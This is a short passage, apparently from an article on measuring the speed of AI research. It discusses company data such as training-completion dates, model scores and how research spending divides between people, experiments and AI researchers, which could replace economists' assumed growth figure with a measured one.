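Companies could provide two other kinds of data much more easily. One is the date each model finished training and its score, including models that nobody outside the company has used. The other is how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. If the report shows how much each of these inputs has grown since 2024, economists could replace the assumed threefold growth in research effort with a measured figure, at least for one company.
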